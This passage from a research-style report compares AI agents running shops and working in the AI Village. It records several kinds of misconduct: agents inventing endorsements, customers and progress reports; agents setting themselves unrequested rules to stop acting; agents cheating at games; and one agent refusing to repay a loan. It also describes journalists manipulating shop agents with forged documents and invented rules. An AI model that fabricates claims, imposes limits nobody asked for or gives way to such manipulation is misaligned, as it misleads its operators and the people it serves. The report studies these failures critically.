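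The likely reason is that Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses. The two agents sometimes chatted all night, and their messages escalated to talk of "eternal transcendence" until the staff stopped this with firmer prompts. Andon Labs had noticed similar escalation in August in an arrangement with a chief executive. When the staff were slow to process refunds, that agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, filled its reasoning with talk of a nuclear apocalypse and created practically meaningless tasks. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite having Seymour Cash as chief executive. Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom T-shirts and other merchandise, was a better addition, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Many of its products made a decent profit.

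Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same months and had no unchanged shop for comparison, so the contribution of each change is unknown. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Claudius became much better at ordinary sales, where the main problem had been missing information, but it remained easy to talk into things. This suggests that tools can help when an agent lacks information but can't make it harder to persuade.

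One engineer, for example, proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered him a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius without any evidence that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, and the staff had to step in. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the models to be helpful, and compares the agents' outlook to that of a friend who wants to be nice.

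### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

All the customers so far worked at AI companies or at firms close to them, and many enjoyed tricking the machine. In mid-November 2025, Anthropic handed a machine to journalists at the Wall Street Journal for about three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked it, describes the test in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules strictly while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and over 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Her colleague Rob Barry then told it that it was violating a company rule, which he had invented, and must stop charging. Claudius set all prices to zero. It also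 bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, Sonnet 4.5 took over, with Seymour Cash as chief executive. The new pair ended the free promotion and for a time refused price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a forged document that gave the business's purpose as bringing "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, along with board minutes suspending Seymour Cash's powers. After the two agents discussed the documents, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

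Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius's behavior may have deteriorated because its context window filled up with conversations and it lost track of its goals and priorities. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that this model had fewer guardrails than the Claude that ordinary users get. The full context window and helpfulness training explain the change after the channel opened equally well, because more customers meant both more text and more requests. The restart with Sonnet 4.5 doesn't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic changed the model and added a boss at the same time.

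In the successful attacks, Barry and Long also gave the agents false information about what the owners wanted, and even an agent devoted to profit might obey its own board. Andon Labs' machines had a similar weakness in August, when customers copied an employee's name on Slack and persuaded an agent to offer MacBooks for $5. The scaffold showed the agent only names, so it could hardly have told the impostors from the employee, and better training in whom to serve would not have helped. A person still had to approve purchases, and no laptops were ordered.

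Half a year later, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One of them sent a fake letter on hotel stationery that claimed to have the backing of senior staff, and Vendo rejected it. It also refused to buy firearms and marijuana. But the many simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the conference. Lichtenberg doesn't name the model, so the result isn't evidence for or against any particular developer.

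### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' agents have served ordinary shoppers only since April 2026. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market in San Francisco, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the store opened, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on the New York Times. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a debit card, and told it to make a profit. Luna found contractors to renovate the premises, interviewed applicants and hired shop staff at $22 to $24 an hour.

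Luna's best-known errors involve stock and schedules. It kept ordering candles in every size and scent. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and put them up for sale in the store. Its scheduling mistakes closed the store for several days. By late April the store had lost about $13,000, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by the Ukrainian outlet BZH, and Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, the figure looks too low, because rent of about $250 a day and one employee's wages of about $180 for eight hours would leave only about $70 to pay for the goods.

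Accommodating customers is not a prominent part of Luna's behavior in these accounts. This gives some support to the idea that the office shops lost so much because their customers were unusually playful, although Luna's newer model and different scaffold could also explain the difference. Luna did invent details when questioned. Moneywise, citing NBC, reports that Luna explained in a telephone interview why it had chosen a certain tea, then emailed minutes later to admit that the store sells no tea. Luna blamed "conversational pressure", but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence.

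In August, Luna dismissed an employee for being late. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises an article from The Decoder, Luna's handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and for dismissal if they continued. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, once by 68 minutes when he was supposed to open the store alone. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.

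Luna may have been accommodating an employee, but Andon Labs offers a different explanation. Barmann (2026) recounts in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the handbook had dropped out of Luna's memory, and that Luna decided to fire him once the company reminded it of the rules. Luna had also told him to "STOP" when he was about to leave the store unattended, so it was able to refuse him. Its quick decision after the reminder suggests that it had not acted earlier more because it lacked the rules than because it was unwilling to enforce them. But Luna acted only after its operators raised the subject, and Pirate Wires quotes Andon Labs as saying that it "needed a nudge". An agent that wants to please its operators might guess what they hope to hear.

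Models may also be becoming less eager to please as developers train them to pursue goals more firmly. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Inc. that training is making models "more ruthless". In Andon Labs' simulated competitions, later Claude models withheld refunds from customers. So Claudius's generosity is best treated as a finding about the 2025 versions of Claude.

Mona, the agent in charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, runs on Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), though the version is unclear. The café opened in mid-April 2026. It had made over $5,700 in sales when Daily Sabah reported on it, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' description of Mona's first purchases. Mona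 ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. The baristas put its strangest orders on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

Luna and Mona offer the closest comparison between developers in real shops, but it is a very weak one. The store and the café sell different things in different countries, and each has had only one agent in charge. Luna's model has probably changed too. Petersson told KTVU that the company would switch to better models as they came out, and TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8 as Luna's model in August. Both agents bought things that anyone in the room would have known were useless, but this may have less to do with Claude or Gemini than with managing a place they had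 never seen.

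## Staying on an assigned goal in the AI Village

Claudius ran its shop badly but kept at it, whereas some agents in the AI Village dropped their assigned goal and worked on something else. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 maintained spreadsheets for weeks at a time, while the Claude models mostly did what the staff had asked. Some newer OpenAI models stray from their goals less, but in 2026 two of them spent months waiting for invitations or permissions that their instructions didn't require.

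People can mean different things when they say that an agent lacks persistence. An agent that loops is still pursuing its goal. AI Digest recounts that for weeks in the spring of 2025, several agents kept typing an email's subject line into the recipient field. An agent that drifts may work energetically, but on something else. Others give up, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it mistook its own misclicks for a broken computer. An agent may also run out of ideas. Tekofsky writes that the models of late 2025 stayed on task longer than earlier ones, but often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. A reminder of the goal might bring back an agent that has drifted, but it won't help one that knows the goal and can't think of a next step.

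### Spreadsheets and bug logs

o3 worked in the Village from 16 April to 30 November 2025, for 520 active hours. It set up the spreadsheet that tracked donations in the first fundraiser, which was useful work at the time, but the habit outlasted the fundraiser. AI Digest's timeline has it spending days of the following summer trying to scroll through the version history of a Google Sheet, when the goal was to design a benchmark and take it. In August the agents had a week to complete as many online games as they could. o3 spent all of it scrolling through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet. By September, according to Tekofsky, in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, it had filled 856 rows of a "master spreadsheet" and ignored every prompt to return to the goal.

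AI Digest's *o3* describes the agent more favorably, as the Village's infrastructure specialist, who built things while others debated strategy. That may be fair for a goal such as fundraising, but a week of online games needs no infrastructure.

GPT-5 joined in August 2025 and began its first goal by creating a spreadsheet. In September, Tekofsky thought it was too soon to judge GPT-5, but in her review of the year she described both it and o3 as notorious for neglecting goals in favour of spreadsheets. From July 2026, its goal was to be the Village's prankster without destroying anything of value. But according to AI Digest's *GPT-5*, it spent much of the time from late August checking that the chapters of Gemini 2.5 Pro's online novels loaded properly. It posted a "receipt" for each chapter, certified hundreds of them in batches of ten, and at one point issued certificates for the receipts.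 When a staff member objected to this kind of record-keeping, GPT-5 agreed that its "evidence discipline" had become overbearing, but kept doing it. It also produced a few real pranks, such as web pages whose surprise appears only in the print preview.

Models from developers other than OpenAI also drifted. In the first week of September 2025, the agents had to form teams and debate each other. They dropped the debates to document supposed software bugs, although the staff repeatedly told them to go back. Of the bugs they reported, 48% could not be reproduced.

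Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, unlike o3, has not abandoned assigned goals for spreadsheets. But GPT-5.2 joined on 12 December 2025, less than three weeks before the end of the year under review. In January 2026, when the agents had to elect a leader, all the GPT agents went off to run an infrastructure team for the election. AI Digest's *GPT-5.2*, which covers the agent's record up to November 2026, describes it as the Village's most reliable verifier, usually checking other agents' work rather than building things itself. This habit is more useful than o3's, but whether it counts as pursuing the assigned goal depends on the goal.

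### What the output counts measure

Tekofsky wrote in September 2025 that the Claude agents were the only ones consistently working at the assigned task. In her review of the year, she reported that Claude Opus 4 won the merchandise competition with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its rivals. She also reported that Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in the chess tournament and built 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 played 8 matches and built 8 exhibits.

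Only the merchandise figure compares Claude with other developers' models. The chess and museum counts compare a Claude model with an older one, so they show that Anthropic's agents became faster, but they don't show whether those agents persist more than GPT or Gemini agents. The merchandise figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Some viewers trolled the agents with stories about surging squirrel stocks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the rivals, never managed to list a product. Opus 4 promoted its store by publishing many articles on Telegraph, a free publishing site, and AI Digest calls these articles spam.

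None of these numbers measures quality. After the merchandise competition, the agents discovered that their T-shirts came in only one size because they had misunderstood the printing company's website. In the chess tournament, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that let the chess program Stockfish choose their moves. The Claude agents refused to use it, so Opus 4.5 presumably won none of its 15 matches by checkmate. In a human-subjects experiment in September 2025, the agents recruited only 39 of the 126 participants they needed and never built the experimental conditions they wanted to compare.

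Counts also undervalue agents that try difficult things. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished little in 2025, but Tekofsky credits it with the best-looking art in the Village and its first real podcast. Some Claude models also inflated their own tallies. The staff's impression over many goals is better evidence that Claude models stay on task. It rests on far more observation than any single count, but the staff didn't use a fixed standard.

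### One agent's blog and another's old project

In November 2025, drift from an assigned goal spread from one agent to others. On the 17th, the staff asked each agent to start a Substack blog, respond to other bloggers and find its own audience. They gave the agents a week and later extended it to two. Seven agents had published something by the first evening.

Then o3 returned to a project from October, when the goal had been to reduce global poverty. An automated program on GitHub kept failing because of errors in a configuration file, where one wrong indent is enough to stop the program. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports more than 17 failed attempts and nine days of debugging. o3 had been editing a copy of the file in a duplicate folder, so its corrections never reached the real one. Several other agents left their blogs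 to help.

By 27 November, o3 and GPT-5 had published nothing since the first day, and GPT-5.1 nothing since the 19th. Gemini 2.5 Pro and all the Claude Opus and Sonnet agents each published a post on the 27th. Claude Opus 4.5, which had arrived two days earlier, was answering readers' comments and private messages. Its blog gained 98 subscribers in a week, more than any other agent's.

Opus 4.5 had an advantage, though, because it joined with an empty memory file and so had no old project to return to. The older Claude agents are a fairer comparison with o3, because they had also worked on the poverty goal. They were still blogging at the end of the second week.

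The helpers had a different reason from o3's for leaving their goal. Nobody had asked o3 to go back to the old project, whereas the others responded to a colleague who needed help. A reader asked Opus 4.5 whether a chatbot trained to follow instructions might be too gullible for long tasks among agents that keep sending it requests. Opus 4.5 agreed that this was a problem and wrote a post about it. Anthropic had offered much the same explanation for Claudius's discounts, with customers in place of colleagues. (Opus 4.5 also answered that reader twice, after a mistaken report from Claude Sonnet 4.5 led it to believe that its first answer didn't exist.)

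### Two fundraisers a year apart

The charity fundraiser is the closest thing to a repeated trial in the Village. On 2 April 2026, a year after the project began, the staff reassigned its first goal, which was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as possible. They excluded the older agents so that four would take part, as in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 April – 9 May | 2 – 24 April |
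| Anthropic agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Claude 3.5 Sonnet until 24 April | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6; Claude Opus 4.7 in the last days |
| OpenAI agents | GPT-4o, then GPT-4.1; o1, then o3 | GPT-5.4 |
| Others | Gemini 2.5 Pro from 24 April | Gemini 3.1 Pro; Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) in the last days |
| Running time | 66 hours | 93 hours |
| Human help | Any viewer could write in the chat | Chat closed to viewers; occasional staff messages and comments from supporters |
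| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |

In 2025, the agents differed sharply in how steadily they worked on their assigned goal. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet the clear top performer. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public and sent out a press release. GPT-4o paused itself day after day for reasons the staff never worked out. GPT-4.1 stayed active, but it took on tasks and dropped them, and it posted incorrect reports about other agents' work until the staff asked it to pause. o1 patiently built a reputation on Reddit by commenting, but Reddit then suspended it for being a bot.

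All the agents wrote planning documents when they could have been raising money, and visitors easily distracted them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a video game for one visitor, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tutored another in mathematics, in Spanish. Even the agent that Tekofsky later described as "always on task" left its task when a visitor in the chat asked it to.

The 2026 team produced far more, including a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, a trivia game and a memory game (AI Digest, *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, 2026). Yet the agents found only 17 donors, who gave an average of $30 each. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) explains that donations in 2025 had come mainly from people who followed the agents, and fewer people followed them in 2026. Viewers could no longer join in the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI agents was no longer new.

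The agents also advertised mostly to other AI agents, who are unlikely donors. They had spent the previous week socialising on websites built for agents, and they kept using those sites. Claude Opus once joined a small blogging platform for agents, called ClawPrint, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. The rule that messages to strangers needed approval also slowed the agents down, and a bug lost all the approval requests from one day.

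The agents' main problem was probably a shortage of people to ask, but a mistaken target may have played a part too. They believed that the 2025 team had raised $232. On 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) announced in *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, a post on a site for programmers, that they had beaten this with $235 and were now hoping for $250. Four days later, a staff member told them that the real figure was nearly $2,000. Donations did not pick up after the correction, as they should have if the low target had been holding the agents back. The agents raised $300 in the eight working days before it and $210 in the nine after.

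The totals are a poor measure of ability or persistence, partly because visitors in 2025 took up much of the agents' time and also provided most of their money. The agents' behaviour is more informative. None of the four main agents in 2026 seems to have left the fundraiser for an unrelated project, as o3 did with its assigned work in the months after the 2025 fundraiser. GPT-5.4 did run short of ideas, however. It repeatedly searched the Village's history to see what was going on, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being given new work. In the last days it changed "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of campaign pages.

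### Agents that wait

In the round of individual goals that began in July 2026, GPT-5.4 was assigned to get as much of its art as possible hung in people's homes, and it worked on this for four months. AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* records that it made dozens of small updates a day to a site with free printable pictures, many of them to text on pages that nobody had visited. It also records three confirmed permanent placements. One placement was a set of three witchy designs for a woman who had asked for something bolder than calm art.

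GPT-5.6 Terra's goal was to maximise the views of a YouTube channel. It published its first short video on the day it arrived and two more in about four months. Early on, it decided that further uploads would be "performative" until it had better viewing statistics. When automated messages told it that it was idling, it replied that it would not "manufacture" activity. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* shows the agent's memory file from the day before the goal ended, in which Terra suspends publishing, promotion and research unless a specific event triggers them.

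GPT-5.6 Luna's goal was to build relationships with agents outside the Village. With the staff's approval, it posted one public message to each of six outside projects, got no reply and never followed up. It then told everyone that it would act only on a "fresh, explicit, Luna-directed invitation", and waited for weeks. AI Digest judged that it ended up with almost no relationships.

In December 2025, when the goal was to perform acts of kindness, the agents sent thank-you emails to strangers. Willison shows one from GPT-5.2 to The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches research skills. Some people regarded such messages as spam, and the staff told the agents not to send unsolicited messages to humans. That instruction gave agents some reason for caution, but Luna's rules went much further and also covered the AI agents it had to contact for its goal. Claude Fable 5, working in the same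 Village, sold stickers and stayed in touch with an outside artist, whose messages it passed on to Luna.

Memory files probably helped make the waiting permanent. Tekofsky noted in 2025 that when an agent has recorded the same belief dozens of times, a correction from the staff is only one line against all the others. When a staff member asked Luna and Terra about the waiting, each conceded that it should sometimes act, then went on waiting. Both agents wrote the waiting rule themselves, however, so memory doesn't explain where it came from. They had separate memories and unrelated goals, which suggests that the tendency comes from the GPT-5.6 models, but they share a chat, so one could have picked it up from the other.

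An older model, GPT-5.1, ended up in a similar position. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.1*, it leaves its idle state only when a message names it and assigns a concrete task. It once treated confusion over whether it was day 464 or 465 of the project as a reason to stand down. Other agents in 2026 checked the clock repeatedly or refused further work because "time is up". The staff have not studied how time pressure affects the agents, so it is unclear whether particular models are prone to this. Waiting after 11 November is weaker evidence about any particular model, because the lead agents of the census goal ordered some agents to wait for an assignment.

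Activity figures, such as Terra's 140 computer actions per hour against 78 for Claude Fable 5, would not show any of this. How agents respond to requests from other agents is a more useful measure. The middle columns of the table come from AI Digest's pages. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that "carried out" means a share of all requests.

| Agent | Requests received | Agreed to | Carried out | Carried out, of those agreed to |
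|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 116 | 90% | 62% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 224 | 96% | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 182 | 82% | 79% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74% | 71% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-5 agreed to nearly every request but left almost a third of those it accepted undone. The GPT-5.6 agents refused more often but did nearly all of what they accepted, though each received fewer than 25 requests. An operator can plan around a refusal more easily than around an accepted request that never gets done.

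Claude agents could stick to a goal for months. Claude Opus 4.6 cited its goal when it refused to send a lender 5,150 units of play money on Manifold, a prediction market, and it was still trading in November, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*. But Claude agents also had some of the same problems as the GPT agents. Claude Opus 4.8 measured its progress by the number of poems it published. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the agent eventually noticed it had kept up the poems but lost sight of the goal they were supposed to serve. It also found that it had been staying quiet because of a rule it had set itself, to "stay low-footprint".

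## False claims of progress in the AI Village

The Claude agents kept to their assigned goals better than most others in 2025, but they often made false claims about their work. That autumn they tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most of the emails contained false claims. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (November 2025), Tekofsky reviewed these emails and considered whether any agent in the Village lies on purpose. She knew of no case in which an agent wrote in its chain of thought that it would lie and then lied, but a later, larger search found 64 such cases.

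### A rejection that became an endorsement

The agents sent their first emails in October 2025, when their goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person is eligible for, and all the Claude agents wrote to charities to promote it. Only Heifer International, an anti-hunger charity, replied. One representative wrote to Opus 4.1 and another to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the tool down.

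According to Tekofsky, Heifer replied only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Opus 4.1 understood this correctly, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this as a sign that the charity had reviewed the tool. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents in the chat that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. According to Kozobarich, the agents recorded the supposed endorsement in memory as something to include in all future outreach.

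The claim then grew from email to email. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable", and at one point that a senior director had tested it. Sonnet 4.5 also told GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, though o3 had done this. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two more organisations were about to start using it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes. Opus 4.1 eventually wrote "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". In the most inflated version that Kozobarich quotes, Heifer's teams were checking more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut their screening time by 90%.

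In an interview from early 2026, *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky compares this to a game of telephone that the agents play with themselves. A slight exaggeration in the notes from one session becomes the starting point for the next. By her rough account, the claim went from "reviewed" to "using" over about ten emails, and to "globally deployed" over ten more. She also recalls that Heifer did review the tool, which would make the first step an exaggeration of something true. Her post is probably more reliable on this point, because she had the emails at hand when she wrote it.

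Opus 4.1's part is the hardest to explain as a misunderstanding. Its memory file, which was included in every prompt, held both the rejection it had received and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Tekofsky calls this doublethink. Opus 4.1 had no reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5, and it could have concluded that a second person at Heifer was more enthusiastic than the first. That would excuse its use of the word "validated", but nothing in its memory file supported the claim of a global deployment.

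In the next batch of emails, the agents made false claims without first misreading a reply. They had built a daily puzzle game, a clone of the New York Times game Connections, and wrote to journalists and podcast hosts about it. Sonnet 4.5 claimed from the start to have followed one games channel "for years". The other agents' first emails were accurate, but within five to ten emails they were making things up too. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers used it as a warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials and user numbers.

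The agents may have made these claims partly because they were writing promotional emails. Such emails usually mention satisfied customers, and a model that has learned to write them may invent customers to mention. The visible reasoning behind Sonnet 3.7's invented numbers included "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which reads like an item on a template. The agents also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen of the 300 emails reached anyone.

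### Seven emails against three hundred

GPT-5 sent seven emails in the same period, which repeated the false claim about Heifer and included made-up endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and o3 sent none. Tekofsky named Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent in the Village so far, largely for this reason.

Seven emails may be too few to show a difference from the four Claude agents, which averaged about 75 each. An agent's emails build on its earlier ones, and most of the Claude agents also started out accurately in the puzzle-game batch, so a Claude agent that had stopped after seven emails might have looked honest too. Seven could be enough if each email were an independent test. If each had a 50% chance of containing a false claim, which is a low estimate for the Claude agents, the chance of seven truthful emails in a row would be 1 in 128.

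Comparing only the first seven emails from each agent would be fairer. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still look worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro in that comparison, since both made false claims early. The other three Claude agents may have been about as truthful as Gemini at that stage, at least when they wrote about the game. It is unknown whether Gemini would have stayed truthful for another 68 emails.

### How o3 came to rely on invented data

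The false claim about Heifer started from a real reply, but o3's false claims often started as placeholders, the dummy names and figures programmers use until they have the real ones. Tekofsky tested this in a separate village by asking agents with empty memories to open a Twitter account. The Claude agents refused on ethical grounds or got stuck on a test to keep bots out, and GPT-5 kept trying. o3 couldn't open an account either, so it made up a username and password and reported those.

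A placeholder does little harm while it is labelled as one, but the label can be lost when an agent condenses its memory, as happened with the note about the silent supplier in the plant shop example. Tekofsky found that o3 would forget it had made the data up, then find reasons why the data existed. In another test with fresh memories, o3 built a personal website for an invented person named Alex Doe. While Tekofsky was writing her post, she saw in o3's memory that it had failed to find some data and had created "synthetic" data instead. She did not find this habit in any other agent.

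The Twitter test is better evidence about a model than most observations from the Village, because all the agents had the same task and none had a history. But it shows only the first step, and Tekofsky inferred the forgetting from o3's older records. Forgotten placeholders could explain why o3 claimed, according to Tekofsky's earlier post, to have a phone, a budget and merchandise sales. They could perhaps also explain the contact list that misled the other agents. They don't explain why o3 once announced a vote count in its own favour without looking at the votes.

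o3's reputation also led people to doubt it when it was right. In August 2025, the agents were searching for a spreadsheet that the staff couldn't find either. The staff concluded that o3 had made it up, and the agents thought the staff were gaslighting them. The spreadsheet did exist, but o3 had forgotten to name it. Kozobarich, in what appears to be an account of the same incident, still describes the document as a hallucination.

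### Reports of work that was never done

Agents also overclaimed in reports to each other and to the staff. In the summer of 2025 they designed a benchmark, a set of tests, and took it themselves. Claude Opus 4 moved through the tests very quickly, often by describing a document instead of writing it or by building a web page with buttons that did nothing. It tried out one such page, gave up on it, and then reported success and claimed features the page didn't have. It said it had completed more than 50 tests, but Tekofsky writes that it had done only a fraction of them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported a working controller for wheeled robots, though it had no robot and hadn't tested the controller.

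During the week of online games, Opus 4.1 said it was winning at Mahjong, a game in which the player clears the board by matching tiles, but it never matched a pair. In the interview, Tekofsky describes a Claude agent, presumably the same one, that praised its own moves in its chain of thought and described how the board looked after each one, while the real board never changed. The agent probably wasn't lying, since its private reasoning contained the same imaginary game as its report.

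Gemini 2.5 Pro also overclaimed, though perhaps less, and it made the opposite mistake too. It was doing very well at an idle game, a kind of game that largely plays itself, but gave up because the screen wouldn't scroll, even though there was nothing to scroll to. GPT-5 reported its games truthfully as far as Tekofsky could tell, and o3 had no results to exaggerate because it was busy with spreadsheets.

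An agent can also wrongly admit to a false claim. Davis, the reader whose question Claude Opus 4.5 answered twice during the blogging goal, describes such a case in *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025). Sonnet 4.5 looked for his comment on its own blog instead of Opus 4.5's, where he had posted it, and then announced the day's "fourth false completion". Opus 4.5 checked, misread the website, and concluded that it had only imagined its answer. It then published an essay repeating this mistake, and a reader had to tell it that the answer was real. By then the agents had learned to suspect their own reports, which made them quicker to accept an accusation but no better at checking it.

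The recorded overclaims from 2026 are often less crude than earlier ones. AI Digest reports that Claude Opus 4.6 once logged 28,200 sudoku "completions" in a day before a staff member told it to stop padding. Opus 4.6 also withdrew a premature claim that all 28 items in a compliance check had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 published a count of daily active users that was actually a count of page requests, which didn't distinguish between visitors. In a passage quoted in AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the agent admits that it "never verified the word matched the measurement". Both agents corrected themselves, which Opus 4 had seldom done, but other agents found some of Opus 4.7's errors first.

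### The search for intent

The emails prompted the staff to look for deliberate deception more systematically. They reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. Typical examples were fake web addresses and actions the agent had never taken. The rate is

$$\frac{64}{109{,}000} \approx 0.059\%,$$

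or about one summary in 1,700.

The rate of one in 1,700 is a share of all the agents' reasoning steps, most of which are probably about where to click or what to open next and give an agent no occasion to lie. The rate would be higher as a share of the claims that agents made to other people. The 64 cases also leave out most of the falsehoods in the Village, which came without any stated intention to lie. There were more than 150 false emails alone, and Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the reasoning behind the Claude agents' emails.

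The summaries can hide an agent's intentions because they shorten its reasoning. If an agent reasons that it has no user numbers and will make some up, the summary may mention only that it is adding user numbers. Sonnet 3.7's line about "traction metrics" could be such a case, or it could be all that the model thought. Full chains of thought are more informative. For example, the shop agent that named an invented pricing team had first written that it shouldn't, which a summary could easily have left out.

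Even a full chain of thought doesn't always show whether a false claim was deliberate. A model may invent something without first writing that it will, or it may repeat a falsehood from its memory file that it has no reason to doubt. The review could also have counted too many cases, because an agent that writes "I'll use a fake address for now" is making something up but may intend to replace it later, as o3 perhaps did with its placeholders. Tekofsky gives only the total for all agents, so the 64 cases don't show which developer's models lie most.

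### Cheating, bluffing and a broken promise

Cheating at a game is different from misreporting the result. In the chess tournament of December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 won with the help of the chess program Stockfish. The agents played on Lichess, a free chess site that bans computer assistance. According to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, a staff member told them they could play there as long as they played only each other. He had been asked whether AI agents could play at all, so it is unclear whether his answer also allowed an agent to let another program choose its moves. The Claude agents refused to use Stockfish, which suggests that they thought it was against the spirit of the tournament.

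The staff later made such rules explicit. In June 2026, many agents that were supposed to be playing video games used solvers, which are programs that work out the right moves. In the message that opened the next round, printed in AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026), the staff told agents not to use code or cheats. Agents that used solvers before this message may have misjudged what the staff wanted, but doing so afterwards broke a rule.

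The staff also say that OpenAI's o3 cheated on a personality test, in a round of tests that AI Digest says began on 22 September 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cheated at the word game Wordle in 2026. Yet GPT-5.5 is unusually careful in what it reports. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* describes how the model ran a daily puzzle site for four months and kept warning that its visitor counts included its own test visits. The model also spent days looking for exaggerations in its own first-aid pages. By contrast, the Claude agents of 2025 refused to cheat at chess but made up customers.

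In the spring of 2026, the agents built a video game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into it. Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied it. When another agent produced the logs, Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with its public messages. Kozobarich reports that the agent that had first noticed the confession eventually apologised for spreading unverified information. The rules allowed saboteurs to deny their role, but the episode shows that these agents can accept a confident denial over a written record.

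Claude Opus 4.6's unpaid loan is a different case, because its promise to repay seems to have been sincere at first. From July 2026, its goal was to earn as much mana (Manifold's play money) as possible. It borrowed 5,000 mana from the user Bayesian and bet heavily on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, partly because it wrongly believed that he had won two Grand Slam titles. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, written by a spectator, uses the Village's recordings to reconstruct what happened next. On the morning of 6 August, the day before the loan was due, Opus 4.6 was considering selling its Sinner bets at a loss to repay the loan.

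Early that afternoon someone broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account and sent most of its mana away. AI Digest puts the amount at 1,765 mana, which was later returned, and says that the agent had left its access token in a file anyone could read. Other users urged Opus 4.6 to pay Bayesian whatever was left. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose goal was the wellbeing of the other agents, warned the Village of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". Opus 4.6 had a note in its memory file to ignore spam, and about half an hour after the warning it rewrote the note to cover "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day it announced that it would not repay even if another user gave it the full amount, because repaying would contradict its goal.

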